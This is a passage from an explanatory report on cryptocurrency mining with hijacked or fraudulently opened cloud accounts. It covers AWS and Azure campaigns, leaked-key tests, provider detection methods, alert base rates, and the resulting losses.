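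The proposal also offers an exemption to providers that have a program for deterring abuse. *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), from the industry group i2Coalition, asked for clearer guidance on how to qualify. Another part of the proposal would make providers report certain customers who train large AI models, and the group wanted providers to be able to rely on what customers certify about those models. Parks's school shows the weakness of relying on a customer's word, although a formal certification would at least make a lie easier to punish.

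The Commerce Department took comments on its proposed rule until 29 April 2024 and doesn't appear to have issued a final rule as of late 2026. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

In November 2026, the department introduced a different kind of customer check through export controls. It had previously advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside those controls, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know the chips will give companies from China and certain other countries remote access to large amounts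 of computing power. Suppliers have to ask whether a foreign data centre has such customers, and it counts as a warning sign if the data centre can't or won't answer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that suppliers and data-centre operators may need to identify their customers' customers. These questions concern where a customer is based and who owns it, so they wouldn't identify an American customer who mines on credit and doesn't pay.

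## Stolen accounts: mining with a real customer's permissions

Charles Parks made up a school to get more computing power, and Matthew Ho forged a driving licence. A miner with a stolen key does not have to fake anything like this, because the real customer has already passed the provider's checks.

### Why the provider accepts a thief's request

The provider checks the permissions attached to a key, regardless of who is using it. If a company allows a user called "build-server" to create virtual machines, and someone steals that user's key and orders a hundred machines, the provider treats the order as it would the company's own. On AWS, programs often identify themselves with an access key, a pair of codes that works until someone switches it off. Tenable, a security vendor, says an active access key gives anyone who has it all of the user's permissions, unless the customer has added further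 controls.

The provider does have other information, such as where the request came from. In cases Microsoft investigated, intruders commonly signed in through proxy services or from unusual places, and Azure gave these sign-ins high risk scores. A customer can set a rule that blocks a risky sign-in or requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. In nearly all the cases, the stolen accounts didn't require a second proof. Microsoft found no signs of password guessing, so it suspects most of the credentials had leaked.

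This suggests that a second proof of identity keeps thieves out, but it doesn't show how often. Microsoft was investigating companies where the thief had already got in, and it doesn't say how many of its other customers lacked the same protection. A second proof is also less useful for access keys, since a program can't read a code off a phone. AWS recommends that programs use short-lived credentials.

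Microsoft notes that trial abuse is easier for the provider to spot than abuse of a stolen account. A new trial account that runs its processors at full load all day has no legitimate work to mask the mining. In a company's account, the mining machines run alongside machines the company ordered, and a new batch can look like ordinary growth. However, the provider can compare the new machines with the company's past usage.

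### Ten minutes on AWS

AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes a campaign that began on 2 November 2025 and affected multiple customers. GuardDuty is AWS's threat detection service. The intruder already had keys for users with nearly full administrative permissions and exploited no flaw in AWS. AWS doesn't explain how the keys leaked.

The intruder connected from an outside hosting company and first looked up how many machines the account's quotas allowed. The intruder then placed a series of test orders, which customers use to check their own setups. AWS checks the permissions for a test order and reports whether a real one would go through, but doesn't start a machine or charge for it. The attack would have ended here if the key had lacked permission to create machines. GuardDuty flagged the unfamiliar network and the unusual requests,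 but it doesn't block requests. AWS suggests that customers who rarely place test orders treat them as an early warning.

The intruder then ordered two forms of computing: containers and virtual machines. Containers are packaged programs that AWS can run without the customer setting up a virtual machine. The intruder created dozens of clusters to hold them, sometimes more than 50 in a single attack. The virtual machines were in 14 groups that AWS can enlarge automatically. The intruder requested graphics processors or AI chips for some groups and ordinary processors for others. Narrower permissions could still have stopped these orders, and quotas could limit them.

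Miners were running within ten minutes of the intruder's first access. To prevent that, someone at the company would have had to receive an alert, work out what was happening and disable the key in less than ten minutes. Even an administrator at her desk would have had little chance of doing this, so in practice only automatic checks could have acted before the mining began.

The intruder also made the miners harder to remove by turning on deletion protection for every virtual machine. This setting is meant to prevent accidental deletion, and victims had to turn it off before they could delete the machines. That is a small nuisance for someone with a few machines, but a clean-up program that only sends delete commands can fail. AWS advises customers to plan for protected machines in advance.

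Finally, the intruder set up a small program that anyone on the internet could start without logging in. AWS notes that companies can forbid public programs like this across all their accounts. The intruder also created a new user with its own key and full access to AWS's email service, apparently for phishing. Deleting only the stolen key would have left the new one working.

### 13,986 machines on paper

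Each of the 14 groups had an initial target of 20 machines and a maximum of 999, for a total of 280 machines at first and up to 13,986 later. These settings don't show how many machines actually ran, because AWS supplies machines only up to the account's quota.

The older default quota, which allowed 144 machines with eight vCPUs each, would have covered about half of the 280 and 1% of the 13,986. The intruder could get more by ordering spot machines, which AWS sells at a discount from spare capacity and counts against a separate quota. Once the groups could grow no further, the intruder ordered individual machines to use up the remaining quota. Those last orders are the best evidence that the quota was the limit, since the intruder had permission to order more machines and evidently wanted them.

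The intruder also requested compute for containers. The request that AWS reproduces is for ten copies of the mining program, each with 16 vCPUs. If the intruder made the same request in each of 50 clusters, the total would be 500 copies and 8,000 vCPUs. AWS doesn't report how many copies started.

An intruder can use as much computing capacity as the customer is allowed to use, which may be far more than the customer does use. For example, a company might run 40 machines in one region and have a quota of 144 in each of ten regions. An intruder could start another 104 in the home region and 1,296 in the other nine, for a total of 1,400. If the company cut its quota to 50 at home and zero elsewhere, the intruder could start only ten.

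Microsoft advises customers to limit unused quota for this reason. However, a company with a low quota has to wait for an increase when it suddenly needs more machines. A low quota also doesn't end the mining, and a thief with a hundred stolen accounts can take ten machines from each. But unlike an alert, a low quota limits the damage even if nobody notices the thief.

### What AWS leaves out

AWS gives a start-up time of ten minutes, which could be a typical time or the fastest one. It doesn't give the detection lag, saying only that GuardDuty "quickly alerted customers", and it doesn't say when the last miner stopped. It also doesn't report the number of victims or the losses.

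The intruder had put the mining container on Docker Hub, a public library of containers, on 29 October, and it was downloaded more than 100,000 times before its removal. That figure is the closest thing to a measure of scale, but it is not a count of victims, since a single attack can download the container many times. At 500 downloads per attack, for example, 100,000 downloads would mean 200 attacks, or fewer if security researchers and automated scanners made some of the downloads.

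Kyle Koeller, who wrote the post, is a security engineer on the GuardDuty team. He calls the product's approach "highly effective in identifying all stages of the attack chain", but he doesn't mention any miner that GuardDuty prevented. He gives much of the credit to a feature that AWS launched at its re:Invent conference in December 2025, a month after the campaign began, so most customers probably didn't have it when the first miners started.

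The start date is also somewhat uncertain. The Hacker News (2025), which received the report before publication, describes 2 November as the day AWS first detected the activity, so the campaign may have started earlier. AWS told the site that it had alerted customers swiftly, even though customers are responsible for the part of the system where the intruder was acting.

### Three hours on Azure

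In the three-hour attack that Microsoft charted, the intruder ordered machines with Nvidia graphics processors in one region after another. The intruder followed the same pattern in several hijacked subscriptions, which are the units Azure uses to group and bill a customer's resources.

The orders were all within the users' permissions, but the accounts that placed them had never created a machine before. Nobody in that company's cloud had used graphics processors, and the regions were also unusual for the company. In other cases, Microsoft saw a user's orders for different kinds of machines suddenly fail one after another because the quota had run out.

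The three hours can't be compared directly with AWS's ten minutes, because AWS measured the time from first access to the first miner, while Microsoft charted the time over which the intruder ordered machines. Miners in the first Azure region may have been running long before the intruder reached the last one. Still, a check an hour into the attack could have prevented much of the mining. For example, if a user has never created a machine, the provider could hold their orders until someone at the company confirms them. This rule would also delay a new employee with a legitimate project.

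Microsoft attributes this exact pattern to one group and accepts that the pattern may change. It argues that some unusual pattern will almost always appear, because a thief has to order machines very quickly to make the attack profitable. This is plausible for a thief who expects to lose the account within a day. But five extra machines running for ten days do as much mining as a hundred running for twelve hours, and they are much easier to miss. Microsoft can only describe attacks that someone noticed, so patient thieves may be missing from its evidence.

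Some intruders also make the attack harder to follow by moving the victim's subscription into another organisation's directory, often one they control. Part of the activity log is then recorded there instead of in the victim's directory. Moving a subscription requires high-level permissions, and Microsoft found that the first user an intruder took over usually had more permissions than necessary.

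### Keys left on GitHub

AWS does act on its own when it finds a customer's key in public. Unit 42's *CloudKeys in the Air* (October 2023) describes a test that shows how well this can work. The researchers put AWS keys in public GitHub repositories to attract a group of miners whose campaign they named EleKtra-Leak. The group's software watched GitHub for new code, copied it and searched it for keys. It apparently ignored AWS accounts that leaked keys often, so the researchers had to create a new account for each attempt.

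GitHub also scans public code for keys, and it notified AWS, which restricted the key's permissions within two minutes of its publication. In the run for which Unit 42 gives exact times, the restriction took effect at 13:30:22, almost four minutes before the thief's first request at 13:34:15. Unit 42 concludes that the restriction would have prevented the attack.

The researchers removed the restriction to see what the thief would have done without it. The thief's software then made more than 400 requests in seven minutes, repeating the same steps in one region after another, and started large machines to mine Monero. Unit 42's main finding, that a thief can launch a full mining operation within five minutes of a key's exposure, therefore comes from an account whose protection the researchers had removed.

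The restriction is a list of forbidden actions that AWS checks whenever the user makes a request. The key still works for anything not on the list that the user already had permission to do. The current list would block several steps of the November 2025 campaign, including ordering machines directly, starting containers and creating a new user. AWS has had to extend the list, and Clark (2024), in *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy*, counts about 29 additions in one update in October 2024.

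AWS leaves the key working so that the customer's own services don't break. It also opens a support case and emails the customer, who is supposed to replace the key. This approach makes sense because AWS can't tell what else depends on the key. A program that uses the key only to read a database, for instance, might fail at once if AWS disabled it.

AWS's post about the November 2025 campaign mentions only alerts and doesn't say whether the company restricted any of the stolen keys. The difference may be partly due to the strength of the evidence. A key on a public page is almost certainly compromised, even if only its owner has used it so far. Unusual use of a key is much weaker evidence, because an employee can also cause it by traveling or starting a new project. Restricting keys automatically on that basis would sometimes block an honest customer.

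### Keys that escape the restriction

EleKtra-Leak continued despite the restriction. Unit 42 believes the group had been active since at least December 2020, four months after AWS created the first version of the restriction. Between 30 August and 6 October 2023, the researchers counted 474 miners paying into the group's wallet. If the group used that wallet only for AWS, each miner was probably one AWS machine. Unit 42 doesn't say whether the count includes machines in its own bait accounts. It suspects that the victims' keys had leaked somewhere other than GitHub, or in a way that AWS didn't detect.

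A small test on GitLab supports this explanation. ramimac.me's *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* (2024) reports that a key stayed public there for a week without a reaction from GitLab or AWS, and no thief used it. The author then turned on GitLab's scanning, with an automatic response that required its top paid plan, and published a key again. AWS restricted that key 22 seconds later, so it could evidently act very fast once another company reported the key.

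AWS's restriction isn't always fast when keys are exposed on GitHub either. Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) describes a test with live keys in 75 private repositories, which the company then made public for between a minute and twelve hours. The first outsider arrived after six minutes, but AWS took between 4.5 and 9 hours to impose its restriction. A thief as fast as EleKtra-Leak could have started miners long before that. GitHub may take longer to scan a repository that has just become public than newly added code, but Codatus didn't test this. Codatus is developing a product that warns customers when a repository becomes public.

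None of the outsiders in that test mined anything. They used the keys 139 times, and in 134 cases they only checked that the key worked. The SANS Internet Storm Center describes a similar test in which nearly all the attempts came from a single company. The first to use a leaked key may be a researcher or a security firm, so the first theft may come later than the first use.

Those times also vary widely. Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) reports a test by Clutch Security, and ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* reports one by Cybenari. Both companies left keys in several of the same places, including PyPI and npm, which are public collections of ready-made code.

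| Where the key was | Clutch Security: time until use | Cybenari: fastest use |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Minutes | 127 seconds |
| PyPI | Several hours | 119 seconds |
| Pastebin, a site for sharing text | Several hours | 50 minutes |
| Docker Hub | Minutes | 6.9 days |
| npm | Never used | Under 60 seconds |

The results are consistent for GitHub but completely contradictory for Docker Hub and npm. The tests used so few keys that the outcome may depend on which scanners were running that week. Keys on GitHub clearly get attention within minutes, but these tests can't show how long a key will last anywhere else.

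Many exposed keys survive for years. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* reports that AWS still accepted 88% of 10,616 leaked keys when the company rechecked them in August 2026. A thief couldn't necessarily mine with all of those, because AWS also accepts keys it has restricted. At least 929 of the 7,590 working keys that belonged to individual users were restricted, and the true number may be much higher, since Truffle could see the permissions of only 1,157 users. On 112 of the keys, AWS had applied a version of the restriction that it stopped using in 2023, so the owners had ignored the warning for about three years or more.

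AWS's restriction can't limit root keys, because it attaches to users, groups and roles, while a root key belongs to the account itself. Nobody can narrow a root key's permissions, although AWS may respond to such leaks in other ways. Of the 64,024 leaked keys in Truffle's wider collection, 10,625, or about one in six, were root keys.

Most of the accounts in Truffle's data look abandoned. The median account whose spending Truffle could read cost its owner three cents in July 2026. An abandoned account may still suit a miner, because its quota doesn't shrink to match its spending and nobody is likely to be watching. Only 262 of the 2,754 accounts whose budgets Truffle could read had a budget alert. Truffle sells software for analysing leaked keys and published these findings to coincide with a product launch, but anyone holding the same keys could check the main result.

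Owners can be slow to revoke leaked keys even when the account matters. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that a contractor for CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, left keys with high-level access to three of its AWS accounts in a public GitHub repository. The contractor had turned off the GitHub setting that normally blocks users from publishing keys, and didn't answer an email from a security firm. The repository went offline soon after journalists and researchers contacted CISA, but the keys remained valid for another 48 hours. The report doesn't say whether AWS had restricted the keys, and there is no sign that anyone used them for mining.

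A customer can close part of this gap itself. The Ministry of Justice's *IAM Exposed Credential Detection and Response* explains how the British ministry handles AWS's warnings about leaked keys on its shared cloud platform. Within seconds, the ministry's software disables the key, blocks everything the user could do and alerts an engineer. This can break a service that depends on the key, but the ministry has chosen to accept that risk for its own services. If AWS did the same, it would impose the risk on customers who hadn't agreed to it. The ministry's software acts only after AWS finds the key, so it can't help with one that leaks where AWS isn't looking.

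## How providers recognise a miner

GitHub can tell AWS about a leaked key, but usually nobody reports it when a miner starts on a rented machine, so the provider or the customer has to recognise the mining. The signs are the machine's network connections, the programs in its memory, its processor use and the behaviour of the account that ordered it. Honest customers can produce all of these signs too.

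### Connections to a mining pool

A miner in a pool has to contact the pool regularly to collect work and submit results. The machine usually looks up the pool's network address by name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address directory, and then connects to that address. The provider runs the network, so it can log both steps without looking inside the machine.

GuardDuty compares these logs with lists of domain names and IP addresses linked to cryptocurrency. AWS's *GuardDuty EC2 finding types* describes one alert for connecting to a listed address and another for looking up a listed name, both high severity by default. Microsoft calls a connection to any mining pool "a strong indication of compromise".

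GuardDuty's alert shows cryptocurrency activity, which isn't necessarily theft. Customers who mine on purpose, or manage cryptocurrency for another reason, can trigger it too. AWS advises these customers to silence the alert only for the machine involved. If they silenced it for the whole account, a thief could mine there without triggering it.

Lists of known mining pools also miss any pool that isn't on them. Pools change their addresses, and a miner can hide the pool behind a relay, as PURPLEURCHIN did. Many miners also encrypt their traffic, which stops a network monitor from reading the mining messages.

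Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CryptoCatch*, tried to recognise encrypted mining traffic by the size and timing of its packets, the small units of data sent across a network. More than half of the mining packets they recorded were between 105 and 110 bytes long, compared with less than 10% of ordinary packets. Their software examines ten packets at a time to find suspicious connections, then sends the greeting a new miner would send to the address at the other end. If the reply follows the rules of a mining protocol, the address belongs to a pool.

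The greeting worked on 147 of 149 pool addresses, including relays and private pools that the team had set up. The two failures were services for mining in a web browser, which apparently respond only to registered users. A thief who runs a private pool could also configure it not to respond to unknown clients, so the method works best against miners who haven't prepared for it.

### Mining programs in memory

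A provider can also look for the mining program itself. Google Cloud does this with Virtual Machine Threat Detection, which reads a machine's memory from the hypervisor, the layer that divides a server into virtual machines. The service scans each machine immediately after it is created and every 30 minutes after that. It needs no software inside the machine, so an intruder who controls the machine has no scanner there to switch off.

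The service compares fingerprints of the programs in memory with those of known mining software. Miners can alter their software to change its fingerprint, so the service also searches for patterns that mining programs share, such as fixed numbers used in the proof-of-work calculation. These numbers are probably harder to disguise, because a miner needs them to get valid results. But legitimate software that checks other people's mining results may contain the same numbers.

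Google can't scan machines that encrypt their memory, and it has limited coverage of miners that run on Windows. It could scan most other machines, but it turns scanning on automatically only for organisations with the Premium tier of its security product, and they can turn it off. Scanning every customer would catch more miners, but Google would then be reading the memory of customers who hadn't asked for it.

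AWS offers an optional service called Runtime Monitoring, which collects logs from inside the machine. It can show which program contacted a mining address, whereas the network logs show only which machine did. According to AWS's *GuardDuty Runtime Monitoring finding types*, an attacker may control some of what these logs contain, such as file paths. These logs are more detailed than Google's view from outside the machine, but an intruder has more chance to tamper with them.

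Microsoft Defender, a family of security products, also monitors both programs and network traffic. The alerts a customer gets for a Linux machine depend on which Defender plans the customer has enabled. Microsoft says alerts based on network traffic may take longer to appear than alerts about suspicious programs.

### Processor use

Mining earns more the harder it works the processor, so attackers have good reason to run a miner at full load all day. The provider can measure a machine's total load from outside. But simulations and AI training also keep processors busy for days, and an attacker can avoid attention by running the miner below full load.

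In *CryptoGuard*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran real miners alongside ordinary web servers and databases. Some of the miners kept their processor use at or below that of the legitimate programs. The team also rebuilt an earlier detector that flags any program using more than 10% of the processor. This detector caught 64% to 81% of the mining samples, depending on the kind of miner and how long it monitored them.

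Researchers often summarise a detector's accuracy with the F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of alarms that are correct and *R* is the share of miners the detector catches. A perfect detector scores 100%. A more sophisticated detector based on processor use scored 98% when miners used at least half of the processor, but only 33% when they used a quarter or less.

Processor checks can limit mining even when they fail to detect it. A miner that uses only an eighth of the processor to avoid detection makes about an eighth as many guesses. The thief needs eight times as many machines to earn the same amount, and may reach the account's quota first.

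CryptoGuard instead records system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file. It scored about 98% whether the miners used an eighth of the processor or three-quarters. However, it needs software on every machine, so the customer has to agree. Park and colleagues emphasise that monitoring used only 0.06% of the processor, but they also report that it raised the processor use of busy servers by an average of 11%.

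### Behaviour out of character

Unusual account activity can reveal a thief before any miner starts, because every order for a machine goes through the provider's own systems. The account activity in the three-hour Azure attack stood out. Microsoft offers alerts for mass orders of machines with graphics processors and for quota changes that follow a risky sign-in.

A miner usually also needs drivers, the software that lets programs use a graphics processor. Microsoft's *Alerts for Azure VM extensions* includes an alert for an account that installs them when it doesn't normally do that. Another alert covers attempts to install them on machines without a graphics processor. Microsoft says this can happen when an attacker installs the drivers many times for mining.

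GuardDuty also compares each machine's behaviour with its past behaviour. It can alert the customer when a machine uses an unfamiliar network port or sends an unusual amount of data to another computer. The alert for unusual amounts of data is unlikely to catch many miners, because mining produces very little traffic. Shi and colleagues had to run their miners for hours to record enough traffic.

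These comparisons require a history of normal use, such as a company running the same forty servers for years. An account opened yesterday has no such history, so behaviour checks are more useful against stolen accounts than against freejacking. They also produce false alarms when an honest company changes its habits.

AWS tries to reduce this problem by combining evidence. *Amazon GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection now supports Amazon EC2 and Amazon ECS* (2025) describes the feature, which AWS credited in its account of the November 2025 campaign. If a suspicious program starts, tries to make itself permanent and then mines, GuardDuty can report all three events as one critical alert. The feature is free for GuardDuty customers and works with the basic plan. *Amazon GuardDuty adds Extended Threat Detection for Amazon EC2 and Amazon ECS* explains that Runtime Monitoring makes this combined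 evidence more complete.

The provider can collect most of this evidence from outside the machine, but the customer often has to turn on a service to benefit from it.

| Evidence | What the provider can see from outside | What the customer has to turn on | Honest work that looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection to a mining pool | Names looked up and addresses contacted | GuardDuty or a Defender plan; Runtime Monitoring to identify the program | Deliberate mining or managing cryptocurrency |
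| Mining program in memory | Memory contents, unless the machine encrypts them | Google's Premium tier, which includes scanning | Software that checks mining results |
| Heavy processor use | Total load | Software on the machine, to record system calls | Simulations and AI training |
| Unusual account behaviour | Every order, sign-in and quota request | GuardDuty or a Defender plan, for alerts | A new project or region |

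Providers presumably also run some of these checks to protect themselves, especially on free trials, but the product documentation covers only the checks they offer to customers.

### Do the tests resemble a real cloud?

AWS, Google and Microsoft don't give detection rates or false-alarm rates in this documentation. Academic studies do, but their results depend heavily on the data.

Shi and colleagues report an F1 score of 99% for recognising mining traffic in the laboratory, where they used similar amounts of mining and ordinary traffic. The ordinary traffic came from a 2017 collection covering 25 users. In a more realistic test on a university campus, they recorded 28,074 encrypted connections over six hours, of which only 150 were mining.

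On its more sensitive setting, the software found 132 of the 150 miners, or 88%, compared with 99% in the laboratory. It also flagged 3.85% of the legitimate connections. This produced about 1,075 false alarms, so only one alarm in nine was correct. The greeting sent to each suspicious address then removed every false alarm without losing any of the 132 miners.

This is the best result in any of these studies, but it may not carry over to a cloud. The team already knew the addresses of all the pools in the test, and none of the miners it found used a pool that ignored unknown clients. The non-mining traffic came from activities such as browsing, video calls and downloads, whereas cloud servers spend much of their time exchanging data with other servers. The software also can't distinguish a researcher who is allowed to mine from a thief.

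CryptoGuard's test looks more like a cloud, with 50 virtual machines and 123 samples of real mining malware. The software first looks for suspicious machines (average F1 score 96%) and then for the mining program on each one (92%). But 100 of the 123 samples came from a single family, and all date from 2021. The team trained the first stage on the first 168 seconds of each five-minute recording and tested it on the last 90 seconds. The test therefore shows that the software can recognise the same miners later in the same recordings, which is much easier than recognising new ones.

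The honest programs in the main test were web servers and databases. It included no simulations or AI training runs, which are the programs most likely to resemble mining. *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (2024) is more useful here because it used legitimate programs that work graphics processors hard. Its prototype caught 80% of the selected miners and wrongly flagged 20% of the selected honest programs. A provider wouldn't see a 20% false-alarm rate across all its customers, since most of them don't run such programs. But customers who rent graphics processors, the machines miners want most, often do.

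### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even a very accurate check produces mostly false alarms if few accounts are hijacked. As an invented example, suppose a provider has a million accounts and thieves have hijacked one in 1,000 of them. The provider's check catches 99% of the hijacked accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest ones.

If a check catches 99% of hijacked accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of honest ones, a provider with 1,000 hijacked accounts and 999,000 honest ones would get 990 correct alerts and 4,995 false ones. Only about one in six of the 5,985 alerts would be correct.

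More generally, if *p* is the share of accounts that thieves have hijacked, *t* is the share of those that the check catches, and *f* is the share of honest accounts it wrongly flags, then the share of alerts that are right is

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Catching more thieves barely raises the share of alerts that are correct. A check that caught all 1,000 would add only ten correct alerts, and five out of six alerts would still be false. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If the check flagged 0.1% of honest accounts instead of 0.5%, about half of the alerts would be correct.

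The same calculation shows why a laboratory score can be misleading. Half of the records in CryptoGuard's first-stage test came from infected machines. At its best setting, the software caught 94% of the infected machines and flagged 1.1% of the clean ones, so nearly 99% of its alarms were correct. If only one machine in 1,000 were infected, the same setting would produce about 940 correct alarms and 11,200 false ones per million machines, and only about one alarm in 13 would be correct.

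A second check can remove most of the false alarms. In the invented example, suppose the provider runs another check on the 5,985 flagged accounts, and that this check is as accurate as the first but its mistakes are unrelated. It would flag about 980 of the hijacked accounts and only 25 of the honest ones, so more than 97% of the remaining alerts would be correct.

In practice, two checks are often wrong about the same accounts. A company starting its first AI project might order types of machine it has never used, install graphics drivers and run its processors at full load, all for the same innocent reason. Shi and colleagues' greeting worked so well because it tested something other than traffic patterns. A legitimate website's traffic may look like mining, but the site would not normally answer the greeting as a mining pool does.

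### Warning and suspending

If the provider in the example suspended every flagged account, it would stop 990 thieves and shut down 4,995 honest customers. Some of those customers would lose a public website or a payment system. If the provider warned them instead, most would spend only a few minutes checking their accounts. A provider can therefore warn a customer on much weaker evidence than it would need to suspend one.

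With about five false alarms for every correct one, suspending flagged accounts does more good than harm only if stopping a thief saves more than five times what a wrongful suspension costs. That could easily be true for a victim facing one of the $300,000 bills Microsoft has seen, but it probably isn't when the thief has started two small machines and a wrongly flagged customer may be running a busy shop.

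The provider's incentives also favour warnings. The victim of a stolen account usually pays for the mining, while a customer whose working website the provider takes down by mistake may move to a competitor. Google Cloud sends abuse notifications and warnings, and advises customers to plan their response in advance. AWS, Google and Microsoft don't say in this documentation how many honest customers they suspend by mistake, so it's hard to judge whether they are too cautious or not cautious enough.

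Some responses also fall between a warning and a suspension. CryptoGuard can block a suspicious program's network connections, which stops a miner from earning anything but leaves the program in place for an administrator to examine. Before it shuts a program down completely, it checks for further evidence, such as an entry in the machine's scheduler that would restart the miner. This protects legitimate programs, but only 40 of the 123 miners used the scheduler that way, so requiring such an entry would leave most of them running.

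People can ignore warnings. *Cloud shadows* (Pranavahebbar, 2025) describes a campaign that Microsoft's security experts had followed since June 2025. The attackers took over poorly protected Azure accounts, many belonging to students, and started virtual machines to guess other people's passwords and send spam rather than to mine cryptocurrency. The people who received alerts often dismissed them as false or harmless because the activity came from Azure's own network addresses.

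The number of alerts made this worse. Pranavahebbar reports that a single machine controlled by the attackers caused more than 800,000. Reading them all at one minute each would take more than six years of full-time work. Pranavahebbar doesn't say how many real alerts people dismissed, or whether they would also have dismissed alerts about mining. But the attackers deleted some of their virtual machines after three or four hours, so anyone who dismissed an alert in the morning and reconsidered it in the afternoon could have found the machine gone.

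## How long the miners ran and what they cost

The final bill depends on how soon the first alert arrives and how long the miners run after it. The miners keep running if someone dismisses a correct alert. Published reports of cryptojacking often give a start-up time or a total loss, but they hardly ever give these two delays.

### Twenty-two seconds

The best-known figures on how fast miners start come from a November 2021 Google report. Google examined 50 recently compromised machines on its cloud and found that intruders had used 43 of them (86%) for mining. Anvilogic's *Google Cloud Threat Horizons* (2021) lists smaller shares for scanning the internet for more victims (10%), attacking other targets (8%) and hosting malware (6%). The shares total more than 100% because intruders used some machines for several purposes.

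Most of the break-ins probably took little skill. According to Dark Reading's *Google Analyzes Methods Behind GCP Workload Attacks*, 48% of the machines had a weak password or none, 26% had a flaw in third-party software and 12% had a faulty configuration.

SC Magazine's *Vast majority of compromised Google Cloud Platform instances executed by cryptominers* reports that in 58% of cases the mining software was on the machine within 22 seconds of the break-in. Google concluded that the attacks were scripted and that a person would have almost no chance of intervening. It advised customers to avoid running vulnerable systems or to automate their response.

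The 58% covers only the mining machines for which Google had timing information, a qualification that Hi-Network's *Google half of compromised cloud instances have weak or no passwords* quotes and SC Magazine omits. Neither article gives the number of those machines, so the figure could mean 25 out of 43 or 7 out of 12. Mechler and Rosenblatt (2021), who announced the findings for Google in *Illicit coin mining, ransomware, APTs target cloud users*, wrote more cautiously that the download "sometimes" happened within 22 seconds. Because Google timed the download, the first miner must have started slightly later.

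The first miners in the AWS campaign of November 2025 were running after ten minutes. TechRadar's *AWS systems targeted by crypto mining scam using hijacked IAM credentials* reports that most of the miners were running within minutes, so AWS's figure is probably closer to typical than to a record. It probably took longer than 22 seconds because an intruder with a stolen key has to look up quotas, order machines and wait for them to start, while one who breaks into a running server already has a machine to mine on.

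### Two days to fix a flaw

In Google's 2021 sample, 40% of the machines had been online for less than eight hours when intruders broke in, and the quickest break-in came 30 minutes after the owner started the machine. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) says that throughout 2025 intruders put miners and other malware on misconfigured machines less than an hour after the machines were created. It doesn't say how often this happened, so comparing the two reports doesn't show whether intruders have become faster.

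The 2026 report describes faster attacks on newly published software flaws. React2Shell, a flaw in a popular framework for building websites, let outsiders run their own programs on a server. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cloud Attackers Now Prefer Vulnerability Exploits Over Credentials, Google Cloud Finds* dates its disclosure to December 2025. Google saw several incidents in which intruders installed miners about 48 hours after the disclosure. Google says the time between a flaw's disclosure and its mass exploitation has shrunk from weeks to days, but it gives examples rather than an average.

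The security firm CrowdStrike also found similar speeds when it looked at attacks on published flaws in the first half of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* reports that in 88% of them, the intrusion came within 48 hours of the flaw's publication. These were intrusions of all kinds, not only mining.

The 48 hours are the time a customer has to fix the software before a break-in, not the time a miner takes to start after one. Google Cloud recommends blocking attacks on a new flaw at the edge of the network within 24 hours and installing the full fix within 72. A customer who met only the second target could have had miners running for a day before the fix, and the fix would not remove them.

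These attacks matter more as intruders rely less on passwords. In the second half of 2025, flawed software gave intruders access in 44.5% of the cases Google analysed. Weak or missing credentials accounted for 27.2%, down from 47.1% half a year earlier.

### Finding the miners and removing them

Google estimates that customers with strong monitoring can discover an intrusion almost immediately, while those without it take days to months, often because nobody notices until the project's owner reports a problem. Google doesn't say what cases the estimate is based on.

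Its own best example is an intrusion in which someone submitted a mining job through an exposed interface on a test machine belonging to Alphabet, Google's parent company. The machine's processor use was high, it was contacting known mining pools, and Google's ordinary abuse detection raised an alert. Software then copied the disk and identified the miner, engineers confirmed how the intruder had got in, and another program isolated the machine. Investigation and containment took less than 60 minutes, compared with days under the older procedure.

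This is close to the best anyone could expect, because the security team already had permission to investigate machines across the organisation and no business depended on this one. Google advises customers to quarantine test machines aggressively but to have a person approve quarantining machines that serve the public, because shutting one down can do as much damage as the attack. Google does not say how long the miner had been running before the alert.

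Removal can also fail after everyone has agreed to it. Google warns that automatic scaling, which replaces machines that disappear, can undo a quarantine and let the intruder back in. In a campaign that Sysdig named AMBERSQUID, the intruders spread their miners over several AWS services that are seldom used for such attacks. *AWS's Hidden Threat* (Brucato, 2023) points out that a victim would have to find and stop the miners in each service separately. The group also avoided ordering large numbers of ordinary virtual machines, which would have required AWS to approve more resources. Brucato estimates that the operation could cost a victim more than $10,000 a day.

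### Half a million dollars at USAID

In autumn 2024, the US Agency for International Development (USAID) learned that someone was mining on its Azure account. FedScoop's *Even the US government can fall victim to cryptojacking*, which draws on documents its reporters saw, describes how the intruder guessed the password to an administrator's account in a test environment, used that account to create a second one, and mined with both. The agency's charges came to about $500,000.

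Microsoft told the agency about the break-in. The agency began monitoring its cloud security alerts continuously only afterwards. It also deleted the two accounts, tightened its password rules and required a second proof of identity for every account.

FedScoop gives no dates for the first miner, the first alert or the end of the mining, so its report doesn't show which delay caused the loss. Microsoft may have noticed the mining late, or its software may have raised an alert in the first hour that nobody at the agency saw. Better detection would have helped only in the first case. Requiring a second proof of identity would probably have kept the intruder out in either case.

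### Two arrests in Ukraine

Ukrainian police arrested a 29-year-old man in Mykolaiv on 9 January 2024 who was suspected of mining cryptocurrency on hijacked cloud accounts, according to the European Union's police agency, Europol (2024). A cloud provider had told Europol about the hijacked accounts a year earlier, in January 2023.

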